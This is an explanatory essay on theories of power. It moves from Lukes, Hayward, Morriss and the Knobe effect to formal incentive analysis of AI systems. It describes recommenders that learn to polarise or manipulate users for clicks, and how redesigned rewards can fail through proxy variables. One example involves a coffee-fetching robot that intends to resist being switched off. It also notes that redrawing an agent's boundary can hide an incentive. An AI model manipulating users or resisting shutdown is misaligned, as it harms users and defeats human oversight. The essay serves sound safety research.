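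Abizadeh then considers a small businessman who would stay whatever the tax rate, because of his family. Hundreds of other owners would leave if taxes rose, so the government keeps taxes low, and he benefits too. If the economy changed so that he and the other owners all wanted better schools and higher taxes to pay for them, the government would make both changes. Abizadeh concludes that the man has power, since what he gets varies with what he wants. But it varies only because the other owners want the same things. If he alone came to want higher taxes, the government would not raise them, so Barry's word, "luck", seems to fit better.

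### When nobody is to blame

In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, a man on a tractor is about to knock down a tenant farmer's shack, and the farmer threatens to shoot him. The driver answers that he has his orders from the bank and the bank has its orders from the East, so perhaps there is nobody to shoot. Hayward and Lukes took the title of their dialogue from this scene because they disagree about whether the farmer is subject to power if the driver is right.

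For Lukes, power belongs to agents whom we can hold responsible for limits on what other people can do. This definition fits the drug company that could have discovered its medicine was dangerous, and a landlord who turns away black tenants. Clarissa Hayward objects that it omits much of what makes housing unequal in American cities. In her example, a family moves to the suburbs for better services and lower taxes, and most people would not blame them. But when many families do the same, the city loses taxes it needs, and those who cannot afford to move are left with worse homes and schools. Hayward thinks researchers should study such a constraint as power if it is significant, unequal in its effects, social in origin and open to change, even when no agent can be held responsible for it.

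Her history of American mortgages strengthens the objection. From the New Deal to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on almost a third of new homes in the country, and fewer than two per cent of the mortgages it insured went to African Americans. It also recommended that neighbourhoods adopt racial covenants to keep them segregated. The officials who ran this programme exercised power on anyone's definition. By 2008, when Hayward was writing, no government agency still discriminated in mortgage lending. Yet white families had built up wealth in their houses and had an interest in protecting it, and their suburbs controlled their own zoning and taxes. The people shut out faced much the same barriers as before, but on Lukes's view, power over them shrank as the responsible officials left.

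Lukes answers that we can criticise and change a structure without calling it power. He wants to keep the word for agents who could have acted otherwise, because powerful people like to blame "the system". After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said that under the Constitution state and local officials were the first responders. The governor of Michigan asked a sheriff in her state to wait for a formal request before sending help, but he ignored her. Lukes infers that the limits of an agent's options are open to dispute, and that officials sometimes claim to have fewer options than they do.

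Hayward agrees that talk of structures can give people an excuse, but points out that the search for culprits can too. Someone who defends American suburbs keeping their tax revenue to themselves can say that no bad people planned the result, so there is nothing to put right. Hayward borrows the idea of shared political responsibility from the philosopher Iris Young. It obliges people who contribute to an unjust outcome to work together to change it, even if none of them is at fault.

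Lukes is closer to Hayward in practice than he seems. He accepts that politicians who did not cause a housing shortage, but are in a position to help remedy it, are "to that extent, responsible and thus powerful". Their power in such a case consists in being able to do something about the problem, not in their aims or past effects. Hayward, similarly, cares about constraints that somebody could change, if only by acting with others. They still differ over families in the suburbs, none of whom could change much alone. Hayward's approach takes those families into account, but it is less useful to a tenant who wants to know which official to approach.

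### What an attribution of power is for

Peter Morriss thinks that many disputes about power depend on why we want to know who has it, and his practical, moral and evaluative uses have already helped to sort the five editors. His distinction between affecting and effecting also bears on all the tests so far. To affect something is to alter it in any way, while to effect something is to bring it about or accomplish it. Morriss holds that influence is concerned with affecting and power with effecting. Fair Start Movement's *What is Power?* (2023), a set of reading notes, quotes his complaint that Lukes and others confuse the two.

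One of Morriss's examples is a financier who goes bankrupt and ruins thousands of people who had invested their savings with him. He affected them badly but accomplished nothing, and Morriss thinks it implausible to call the crash an exercise of power. The distinction works well for this case, at least if we look only at the crash. But the financier had held those people's savings for years and could have put the money somewhere safer. He had power over them all that time, even though he was not exercising it in the week he went bankrupt.

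Morriss also thinks that someone can effect a result without causing it. He borrows the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of a machine that produces rain within six hours. If it is going to rain that afternoon anyway, the machine's owner cannot change whether it rains that day, but she can make sure that it does. A gardener cares only that the plants get water, and for that purpose the owner has power over the rain on wet days as well as dry ones. A test like Dahl's would not count her power on wet days, because the machine changes nothing then. Similarly, a candidate who wants to be certain of winning has a reason to court the editor, even if she might win without the editor's support.

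The three uses call for different evidence. For practical purposes, we need to know only what someone could accomplish if she chose to. In moral contexts, Morriss says, people can escape blame for an event by showing that they could not have brought it about, and we can accuse them of an omission by showing that they could have prevented it and did not. Aims matter least when we evaluate a society. If a man cannot get out of a locked room, Morriss writes, it makes no difference to him whether someone locked him in deliberately or by mistake, or whether the wind blew the door shut.

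Abel might disagree. He can plead with, bargain with or threaten a person who has the key, and he has reason to worry about what she will do next. None of this applies to the wind. Lukes makes a similar objection to Morriss, that if we speak only of what people have the power to do, we lose sight of the fact that power is exercised over others. Morriss replies that we can describe the key-holder well by listing what she is able to do, including keeping Abel in. That is true, but we would then have to look for her, and someone who measured only Abel's freedom to leave would have no reason to look.

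A single complaint can also combine the three uses. Residents who say the editor has too much power over the town may be blaming her, warning the next candidate and asking for a second newspaper.

### Whether "intended" is a neutral test

Wrong's test was attractive partly because what someone intended is a matter of fact. But people's values seem to influence their judgments of what someone intended, too.

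Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested this on 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half of them, chosen at random, read about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. He says that he does not care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other half read the same story, except that the programme would help the environment. Eighty-two per cent of the first group said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of the second group said that he helped it intentionally.

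A second experiment, with 42 people, used two stories about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill and sends his men to the top of it. This puts them in the line of fire in one story and takes them out of it in the other. In the first case, 77 per cent said that he intentionally put the soldiers in danger, but in the second only 30 per cent said that he intentionally took them out of it.

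Other researchers have usually found the same pattern. *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project by Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), repeated the experiment. The effect was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original, according to *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications.

Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, presented the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even wider gap. In their sample, 90.5 per cent said that he harmed the environment intentionally, and 7.5 per cent said that he helped it intentionally. With other characteristics held constant, the gap was about 11 percentage points wider among managers than among other respondents, and about 20 points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among people with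 no migration background.

At least one study is an exception. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh gave each of 416 Iranian university students one of sixteen stories and did not find the effect. With only 26 students per story, the study could have missed a small difference, but it should have detected one as large as Knobe's. Both the stories and the population were new, so it is hard to say which explains the result.

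Researchers disagree about why people answer as they do. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the literature, sorts their explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that do not. Knobe suggested that blame may explain the answers. On a scale from 0 to 6, his respondents gave the agents an average of 4.8 for blame when the side effect was bad, but 1.4 for praise when it was good. Those who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the effect intentional. He came to think that the concept of intentional action is itself partly moral. As Knobe notes in a reply to them, Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman accept that people talk this way, but doubt that it reveals people's concept of intentional action. If someone asks whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, a plain "no" sounds like an excuse for him, so people may say "yes" instead.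 Others think that respondents are making a mistake. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues doubt that any one explanation is true of everybody, because some people do not show the effect and its strength varies between groups.

Much like the editor in version 3, the chairman expects the side effect, does not need it and goes ahead. If people judge the editor as they judge the chairman, those who deplore the fear will say that she frightened the town intentionally. If the same page had reassured everyone instead, few would say that she did so intentionally. A researcher who relied on such answers to apply Wrong's definition would end up close to Lukes's 1974 definition, which counted an effect as power only when it went against people's interests.

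Even given these experiments, there may still be a fact about what the chairman intended. Knobe asked whether he harmed the environment "intentionally", a word that covers more than ends and means. The narrow test asks only whether the plan would have worked without the effect. It would have, whether the effect was harm or help, so the test can be neutral when we know the plan. The chairman announces his plan in the stories, but real editors and company directors seldom do. Observers then have to infer the plan from what happened, and they will usually have an opinion about what happened.

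People may apply another standard when the agent is not human. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues described the same events to different groups, with a person as the agent for one group and a machine for the other. They concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, software that frightened a town while selecting crime stories would get less credit than a human editor for not intending to. The contrast is probably not sharp, since the outcome affected what Knobe's respondents said about a man's intentions. Outcomes also counted separately from intentions in the German survey, where respondents who said that the chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally still gave him an average of 3.7 for blame on a scale from 1 to 6.

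The table below shows, for each test and each of the five editors, whether the fear, the changed votes or both count as exercises of power over readers. Hayward's test concerns the town's reliance on a single daily paper, which is the same in every version. Morriss's practical use concerns what the editor could do with this front page if she chose, whatever her aim on the day.

| Test | Version 1: wants votes, uses fear | Version 2: wants sales, uses fear | Version 3: expects fear and votes | Version 4: never checked | Version 5: freak storm |
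|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, intention and foresight | Both | Fear | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Wrong, foresight enough | Both | Both | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Lukes (2005), responsible agent | Both | Both | Both | Both | Neither |
| Favourable attitude that helps explain the act | Both | Fear | Neither, unless a welcome effect fits a wider aim | Neither, on a narrow reading | Neither, on a narrow reading |
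| Barry, change in the desired direction | Both | Fear | Only what she wanted | Neither | Neither |
| Hayward, changeable social constraint | Both, if the town could have other papers | Same as version 1 | Same as version 1 | Same as version 1 | Same as version 1 |
| Morriss, effecting | Both | Fear | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Morriss, practical use | Both | Both | Both | Both, once someone tells her | Neither, since the page normally calms people |

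## Variables an AI system has reason to control and variables it merely affects

It is hard to know whether the newspaper editor was using her readers' fear or merely causing it, because that depends on a plan she may never reveal. Many AI systems avoid part of this difficulty because engineers write down what the system should maximise. A recommender, the software that picks which posts a social network user sees next, might have no goal except clicks. A researcher can then ask whether a given effect on the user leads to clicks, without guessing at anyone's motives. They can use a causal influence diagram to answer this, a graph whose arrows show causal influence among a decision, the things it affects and the agent's utility.

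### Drawing a recommender

Each node in the graph stands for a variable, which is anything that can turn out in more than one way. A rectangle marks the decision, and a diamond marks the utility, the quantity the system maximises. The other nodes represent features of the world. An arrow from one node to another means the first may directly influence the second. An arrow into the decision also shows what information the system has when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and none starts at the utility node.

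In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use a recommender as one of their main examples. It chooses which posts to show, and its utility is the number of clicks. Their diagram includes the user's opinions before and after seeing the posts. An arrow runs from the posts to clicks, because some posts are more enticing than others, and another runs from the posts to the later opinions. There is also an arrow from the later opinions to clicks, because people with different opinions click on different things. The designers want posts that suit each user's interests, but they don't want the system to polarise people to make their clicks easier to predict.

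Influence diagrams were originally meant to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a system will do if it maximises its utility well. They make predictions about policies, which are rules for what an agent does in each situation, and in particular about optimal policies, which give the highest expected utility. An incentive in this sense is a feature of the system's situation and its objective. The system does not have to want anything to have an incentive, and a badly trained system may fail to act on one.

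The arrows show only which variables can influence which. To calculate anything, a researcher also needs a rule for each node that determines its value from chance and the values of the nodes pointing to it. For example, a user might click on a cookery post half the time if she likes cooking and a tenth of the time if she doesn't. Many different sets of rules fit the same diagram.

### What an instrumental control incentive is

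An agent may benefit from controlling a variable that it cannot influence. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would benefit from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler doesn't affect it. Similarly, a recommender might get more clicks if its users had arrived with different opinions, but no post can change what they thought before they arrived. Decision theorists say that such variables have "value of control". This is a poor guide to what an agent will do, because it ignores whether the agent can influence them.

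Everitt and colleagues therefore define a narrower notion, the instrumental control incentive, which is present on a variable when the agent's decision can change its utility by way of that variable. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions, and an observer sees only the total effect. To isolate the effect through opinions, we imagine two runs of the same situation. In the first, the system shows some alternative selection of posts, and we record the user's resulting opinions. In the second, the system shows the posts that its optimal policy selects, but we give the user the opinions recorded in the first run. The number of clicks in the second run is a "nested counterfactual", because it contains one what-if inside another. If the expected number of clicks differs from what the optimal policy would normally get, there is an instrumental control incentive on the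 user's opinions.

The definition can also be put in symbols. Let U(a, X(b)) be the utility when the agent decides a but the variable X takes the value it would have had if the agent had decided b. Then there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal decision d, some alternative d′ gives

E[U(d, X(d′))] ≠ E[U(d, X(d))],

where E stands for the expected value, given what the agent knows when it decides. The difference between the two sides is what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, the part of a cause's effect that passes through a particular intermediate step.

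Everitt and colleagues later explained the same idea by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through the user's opinions, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the number of clicks, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

The definition excludes side effects by design. Suppose the posts that get the most clicks also keep people awake until two in the morning, and tired people click exactly as often as rested ones. Every optimal policy then reduces users' sleep, but there is no instrumental control incentive on sleep, because sleep has no influence on clicks.

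The results for the editor's cases are much the same as before. In version 2, where frightened people buy more papers, her choice of front page influences fear and fear influences sales, so she has an instrumental control incentive on fear. In version 3, the street names sell the papers and readers' fear has no influence on sales, so she has no such incentive. This is similar to the rough test of asking whether the plan would still work without the effect, but a researcher can now calculate the answer.

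The definition depends on how the world works, not on what the editor believes about it. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that formal definitions of intention differ here because they use a model of what the agent believes. Suppose an editor who thinks only about street names has been selling papers through fear for years. Fear is then subject to an instrumental control incentive, although she never intended to use it as a means. That result would be odd if we were deciding whether to blame her, but it is more useful for a recommender that learns by trial and error, because training strengthens whatever brings in clicks. If posts get clicks by frightening people, the system may come to show more of them even if nothing in the software represents fear.

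### What the arrows can rule out

A researcher often knows which variables influence which without knowing by how much. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with arrows showing these influences is enough to determine whether an instrumental control incentive on a variable is possible. The diagram allows one if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows forwards, leads from the decision through that variable to the utility.

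One half of the proof is simple. If no path leads from the posts to the user's opinions, showing different posts doesn't change those opinions. If no path leads from the opinions to clicks, changing the opinions doesn't change the number of clicks. In either case, the second imagined run gives the same number of clicks as normal, so the system has no incentive to control the user's opinions.

The other half of the proof constructs a case in which the incentive exists. The decision is either 0 or 1, and each variable along the path copies the one before it, so opinion copies the decision and clicks copy opinion. The best decision is 1, which produces one click. If we then give the user the opinion she would have had under decision 0, clicks fall to zero. The same construction works for any diagram that contains such a path.

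The second half shows only that some set of rules produces an incentive, and those may not be the rules of the actual world. Suppose that polarised opinions raise the chance of a click by 0.3 for half the users and lower it by 0.3 for the other half, and the system cannot tell the two groups apart. A path still runs from posts through opinions to clicks, but the gains and losses cancel out, so there is no instrumental control incentive on opinions.

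Carey gives an example with more than one decision. An agent sets the two dials of a combination lock one after the other and earns a reward only if the lock opens. The combination is 9-9. If the first dial is at 9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second, because its position decides whether the lock opens. If the first dial is at 8, the lock stays shut whatever happens to the second, so the agent has no such incentive, even though the diagram is the same.

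A diagram can rule an incentive out, but it cannot prove that one exists. Carey says that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows it. He suggests that a proof about this might be possible, since a similar result holds for statistical dependence. When a graph allows two variables to depend on each other, they do so under almost all sets of rules. Even such a proof would not show how strong an incentive was, because the path in the diagram looks the same whether polarisation adds one click in a million or doubles the total.

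Ruling out an incentive also requires the right diagram. A missing arrow means that there is no influence, which is much harder to establish than the possible influence an arrow represents. Everitt and colleagues accept that their method requires knowledge of the causal relationships, but argue that these often follow from the designers' choices. An engineer who writes the reward for a recommender knows which variables the reward depends on, even if she knows little about how posts change people's opinions.

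### Calm posts and outrage posts

A small example shows how a system's incentive to influence something can differ from its actual influence on it. Suppose a recommender chooses between calm posts and outrage posts. The chance of a click has a direct part, which depends on how enticing the post is, and an opinion part, which depends on how polarised the user has become. Calm posts have a direct chance of 0.5 and do not change the user's opinion. Outrage posts have a direct chance of 0.4, but they polarise the user, which adds 0.3.

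If the system is rewarded for actual clicks, it picks outrage posts, which have a 0.7 chance of a click, over calm ones, which have a 0.5 chance. To check for an instrumental control incentive, we keep the outrage posts but give the user the opinion she would have had after calm ones. The chance of a click falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The system's decision therefore affects its utility through the user's opinion, so the incentive is present. In this case the polarisation also explains the choice, because without it outrage posts would have been less likely to get a click than calm ones.

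Everitt and colleagues propose removing the incentive by changing the reward. The designers train a separate model to predict what the user would have clicked on with her original opinions, and they reward the recommender for those predicted clicks instead of real ones. This is a path-specific objective, which credits an agent only for effects that do not pass through a chosen part of the world. To exclude the effects of earlier posts on the user, they suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered by itself. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it still has a reason to choose posts that people like.

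With this reward, outrage earns 0.4 and calm earns 0.5, so the system picks calm and the user's opinion stays as it was.

Suppose instead that outrage posts are directly more enticing than calm ones, with a direct chance of 0.6. The reward still leaves out the change in opinion, so outrage earns 0.6, calm earns 0.5, and the system picks outrage. The user becomes just as polarised as she did under the original reward. But no path leads from her changed opinion to the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it. The change is a side effect, like the fears of the readers in version 3.

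A system can also have an incentive to influence a user without actually doing so. Suppose that outrage posts are so unpleasant that their direct chance is only 0.1, and that the reward is again for actual clicks. Outrage earns 0.4 in total, so the system picks calm and the user's opinion does not change. But if the system had two copies of its decision, it could use one to show calm posts and the other to polarise the user, and earn 0.8. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on her opinion, even though the optimal policy does not change it. This might still worry a designer, because if somebody later wrote less unpleasant outrage posts, the system would switch to them once their direct chance rose above 0.2.

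The new reward removes any reason for the system to give up direct clicks in order to polarise people. If outrage has a 0.4 chance of getting a direct click, showing it lowers the system's chance of a direct click by 0.1, which is worthwhile only if the system gets credit for the polarisation. If outrage has a 0.6 chance, showing it sacrifices no direct clicks, so removing the credit doesn't change what the system does.

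### The sword and the mace

An early version of this work used the term "control incentive". In their post *Counterfactual control incentives*, Gorman and Stuart Armstrong accept the theorem but argue that the redesigned reward can fail to stop manipulation. In their example, a mobile game company wants new players to buy expensive items, so its software matches each newcomer against a stronger opponent who is carrying one. The newcomer loses, concludes that the item was responsible, and buys it. The decision is the choice of opponent, the utility is what the player spends, and the player's ranking of the items lies on a path from the decision to the utility.

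In the first version of the example, the game has a longsword and a much more expensive "Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword Of Doom", which is covered in special effects but no better in a fight, and new players know this. If the software is rewarded for actual spending, it will choose an opponent with the flashy sword, because a player who loses to it comes to overrate it. Suppose the designers instead reward the software for what the player would have spent with her original ranking. She would have bought the cheaper longsword whichever opponent she faced, so the software gains nothing by misleading her. Gorman and Armstrong agree that the redesign works here, although they note that such methods often allow the bad choice and remove only part of the incentive to make it. Here both opponents earn the software the same reward, so it could still choose the one with the flashy sword.

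A reader commenting on Gorman's post gives another case where the redesign helps. A recommender shows a user up to five posts, each appearing only if she clicked on the one before. She clicks on a cat post half the time. She clicks on a first panda post only 40 per cent of the time, but if she does, she becomes so fond of pandas that she clicks on all the rest. The expected number of clicks is about 0.97 for five cat posts and 2 for five panda posts, so a system that maximises actual clicks shows pandas. If the system ignores the change in her opinion, its estimate for pandas falls to about 0.66, so it shows cats. The reader adds that the method cannot help if every available post changes people's opinions, since the system has to show something.

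In Gorman and Armstrong's second version, a mace replaces the flashy sword. It is as good as the longsword, but players handle it differently. A newcomer who loses to a mace comes to overrate maces and also begins to learn how to use one. The designers want the software to ignore the overrating but take the learning into account. It must therefore predict what a player would buy if she had learned about maces but still thought them no better than swords. It may never have observed such a player, because the two changes always occur together.

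Two explanations then fit the data equally well. Players may buy the mace because they overrate it or because they have learned to use it. If the software relies on the first explanation, resetting the ranking removes the predicted sale, and the redesign works. If it relies on the second, knowledge of maces has become a proxy for the mistaken ranking. Resetting the ranking then doesn't change the predictions, and the software keeps matching newcomers against opponents with maces.

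More data may not solve the problem. Gorman and Armstrong imagine that the software eventually finds one player who learned about maces without overrating them, an artist who bought the mace for its looks and never noticed which weapon was stronger. The software would then use that one player's behaviour to plan how it treats everyone. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that when such variables are correlated, either the manipulation will continue or the system's behaviour will become unpredictable.

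The same thing could happen to the recommender with a direct chance of 0.4 for outrage. Suppose everyone the posts polarise also starts following angry accounts. The designers' model resets the user's opinion but not the list of accounts she follows. If the model attributes the extra 0.3 to opinion, outrage scores 0.4 and the system picks calm. If it attributes the 0.3 to the accounts, outrage scores 0.7 and the system picks outrage. In the second case, the system gives up 0.1 in direct clicks to produce a change that occurs only in polarised people, just as it would if its reward included the polarisation. This is worse than the case with a direct chance of 0.6, where outrage would be the best choice even if it polarised nobody.

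One of the researchers behind the framework replied beneath Gorman's post. He agreed that an agent may change a variable as a side effect of pursuing its objective, even without a control incentive on that variable. He added that this is especially true when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. In his view, the concept captures the agent's instrumental goals, the things it has reason to bring about because they help with something else. To make this clearer, the group had changed the term to "instrumental control incentive" in the paper's latest version.

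The critics answered that the problem was more dangerous than that, because a system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. The reply was only that there might be "some interesting subtleties" there.

The new name deals with the first half of the objection, since nobody who reads "instrumental" should expect the concept to cover side effects, but it does not deal with the mace. The theorem still holds, because it concerns a reward that ignores the player's ranking, whereas the software's reward in the second version counts the effects of the changed ranking under another name. But designers who diagram the system they meant to build would find no path through the ranking and conclude that they had removed the incentive. To discover their mistake, they would have to check which variables the trained model relies on. In their later account, Everitt and colleagues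 say that more work is needed to understand when a system has an incentive to use one variable as a proxy for another.

### Impact incentives

The instrumental control incentive does not cover side effects, so Carey supplies a broader term. An impact incentive covers both the variables that an agent has reason to control and those that optimal behaviour predictably changes as a side effect. His example is a recommender whose videos change a user's preferences, though she would have preferred to click on them even before that change. This is the same situation as the one with a direct chance of 0.6.

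To apply the definition, a researcher chooses a baseline policy, a measure of distance between values of the variable, and a threshold. An impact incentive is present if every optimal policy moves the variable further than the threshold from its value under the baseline policy. Suppose the baseline is a recommender that shows only calm posts, and a survey measures polarisation from 0 to 10. The user scores 2 after calm posts and 5 after outrage posts. With a direct chance of 0.6, the only optimal policy is to show outrage posts, so the distance is 3, and there is an impact incentive on her opinion for any threshold below 3.

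The word "every" matters because, if calm and outrage earned exactly the same, showing calm posts would be an optimal policy, and there would be no impact incentive relative to the calm baseline. Carey describes the definition as a test of whether requiring optimality itself changes how the variable turns out. As printed, the definition applies only to variables that the decision cannot influence. This must be a slip, because the theorem that follows requires the opposite.

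Dahl's definition of power also depends on a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, but Dahl does not specify what "otherwise" refers to. Carey's definition requires the researcher to choose the comparison. This choice affects the result, because a recommender might polarise people a great deal compared with a chronological feed but hardly at all compared with a rival company's recommender.

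The diagram test for an impact incentive is also broader than the one for an instrumental control incentive. A diagram allows an impact incentive on a variable if and only if one directed path leads from the decision to that variable and another leads from the decision to the utility. The two paths may be entirely separate. The second path is necessary because, if the decision cannot affect the utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so optimality does not require any change. In the diagram of the redesigned recommender, one arrow goes from the posts to the user's later opinions and another path goes from the posts to predicted clicks. The diagram therefore allows an impact incentive on opinions but not an instrumental control incentive.

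Any diagram that allows the narrower incentive also allows the wider one, because a path that runs through a variable to the utility contains a path to that variable. But the wider test rules out very little. If a system's decisions affect its utility at all, the test allows an impact incentive on everything else those decisions affect. For a recommender, this could include its users' sleep, their friendships and the electricity bill, and the diagram does not show which of them will change by much.

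The two notions lead to different conclusions once the rules are known. The table shows the result of applying each to the recommender's opinion variable, with calm posts as the baseline and a threshold of 1.

| Direct chance for outrage | What the reward counts | Calm earns | Outrage earns | System picks | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Actual clicks | 0.5 | 0.7 | Outrage | Yes | Yes |
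| 0.4 | Clicks with original opinion | 0.5 | 0.4 | Calm | No | No |
| 0.6 | Actual clicks | 0.5 | 0.9 | Outrage | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | Clicks with original opinion | 0.5 | 0.6 | Outrage | No | Yes |
| 0.1 | Actual clicks | 0.5 | 0.4 | Calm | Yes | No |

Carey writes that an impact incentive applies to any variable with an instrumental control incentive. The last row of the table shows that this depends on the baseline. The system could gain by influencing the user's opinion, but its best policy leaves her opinion exactly as the calm baseline would have, so there is no impact incentive. If the baseline were a recommender that showed only outrage, there would be one.

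The third row shows a limit of the narrower notion. When the reward counts actual clicks and outrage has a direct chance of 0.6, the system would pick outrage even if it polarised nobody. Changing opinions brings in extra clicks but doesn't affect the choice, yet under the definition the system still has an incentive to influence opinion. Formal definitions of intention are stricter and require that the effect made the difference to the choice.

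An attempt to reduce one kind of incentive can create the other. Some researchers have proposed an impact measure, a penalty in the agent's objective for moving a variable away from its baseline. Suppose the recommender in the fourth row loses 0.1 for every point by which the user's polarisation differs from 2. Outrage now earns 0.3 and calm still earns 0.5, so the system picks calm and the impact incentive disappears. But the penalty makes the reward depend on the user's opinion. As Carey points out, this gives the system an instrumental control incentive on the variable the designers wanted to protect, since it will try to keep that variable close to the baseline. An instrumental control incentive is therefore not always a bad sign. It may lead a system to keep someone's opinions where they were, although some users would object to that too.

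Both notions depend on which part of the software a researcher treats as the agent. Carey illustrates this with Q-learning, a method in which software learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and then takes the action with the highest estimate. In his example, an action changes the state of the world, and the new state affects the reward. If the whole program is the agent and the reward is its utility, a path runs from the action through the new state to the reward, and the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on the new state. But a researcher could instead treat only the part of the program that picks the highest estimate as the agent. Its utility is then the estimate, which depends on the present state and the action. The new state is no longer on a path to the utility, so the diagram no longer allows an instrumental control incentive on it.

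The program is the same in both of Carey's drawings, and Carey warns that any harmful influence on the new state may still be finely tuned to the agent's objective. Everitt and colleagues later describe a similar case, in which one part of a program chooses actions and another part scores them. The first part behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world, although it does not meet the definition. The impact incentive depends less on how the program is drawn. Both of Carey's drawings allow an impact incentive on the new state, because in both the action leads to that state and to the utility.

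The editor in version 2 could make her readers' fear look like a side effect by describing her plan differently, and a researcher can do much the same for a program by changing where the agent's boundary is drawn. A company that wanted to show that its recommender had no reason to change people's opinions could redraw the boundary in this way, but its users would still see the same posts.

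## Inferring from behaviour what a system intends

An agent can have an incentive to produce an effect that would benefit it, even if that effect is not why it acted as it did. The recommender whose outrage posts were too unpleasant to be worth showing had an incentive to polarise its users, but an aim of polarising them would not explain why it chose calm posts. To find out what a system intended, a researcher has to examine the choice it made.

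### The burning garage

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether an agent intended an outcome. In its simplest version, the agent intended the outcome if guaranteeing it under some other action would have made that action just as good for the agent.

Their first example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer would have paid him without the fire, he would have had no reason to light it, so he intended to get the payout. If Alice's car had been going to burn whatever he did, he would still have lit the fire to get the money, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

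This test is whether the agent would still act if the effect were going to happen anyway, whereas the rough test for the newspaper editor was whether her plan would still work without the effect. If readers were going to be frightened anyway, the editor in version 2 could print the council business instead and sell just as many papers, so she intended the fear. The editor in version 3 would lose the sales that the street names bring in, so she did not intend the fear.

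The test also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it would skip either step if the result were certain without it. But a system can affect something on purpose without intending the result. Suppose a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who would certainly die without surgery, and the patient dies anyway. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but it did not intend the death, because a guarantee of death would not have made withholding surgery any more attractive.

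Intentions also depend on what the agent believes. For example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill his uncle when he gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. Ward and colleagues therefore apply the test to a causal diagram of the world as the agent sees it.

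### Why the definition needs minimal sets

The simple version fails when someone acts for several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the money is worth 5. Giving is then worth 12 − 5 = 7, and keeping the money is worth 0. If any one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth 4, which is less than 7, so she would still give. The simple version therefore wrongly implies that she intended none of the three benefits.

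The refined definition therefore applies the test to sets of outcomes. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set that passes the test and contains no smaller set that also passes. If two of the benefits were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 8, and Alice would keep it. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so each is intended. Alice also starts receiving the charity's newsletter, but that outcome never counts as intended, because any set that passes with it also passes without it.

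The same condition applies to the circumstances in which an outcome occurs, which Ward and colleagues call settings. For example, a spy sends signals that lure enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes the signal gets lost, and the submarine picks a direction at random and hits a mine anyway. The spy wanted that result but did not cause it. The definition excludes those settings because guaranteeing the result would change nothing, as it would have happened whatever the spy did.

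In symbols, let π be the policy the agent followed and π̂ an alternative. Let Y(π) mean that the outcomes in the set Y take the values they would have had under π, in the chosen settings. The set passes if

E[U(π)] ≤ E[U(π̂, Y(π))].

Here the researcher keeps the effects fixed and changes the decision, whereas to find an instrumental control incentive she keeps the decision fixed and changes its effect on one variable.

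### What the new definition repairs

The idea of minimal sets comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). They imagine a man who plants a bomb at a restaurant table because he wants both people lunching there dead. If either had been certain to survive, he would still have planted it to kill the other. A naive test that considers each death separately would conclude that he intended neither. Considering the two deaths as a set avoids this mistake.

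Their definition first identifies the variables that the agent was trying to affect, much as above, and then treats the best value the agent thought possible for those variables as the intended one. Ward and colleagues show why the second step is a problem, using a recommender that earns reward when a user watches. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the most reward, though nothing the recommender does can make it happen. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" only in cases where she is asleep, whereas under the new one, it intends her to watch only in cases where its choice of video makes her do so. More generally, they prove that an agent's decision must be an actual cause, in the agent's own model, of anything the agent intentionally brings about.

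They also prove that the diagram test for instrumental control incentives applies to intention, so an agent can intend an outcome only if that outcome lies on a directed path from the decision to the utility. If designers remove every such path through a user's opinions, the system cannot intend to change those opinions, as long as its own model of the world has no such path either.

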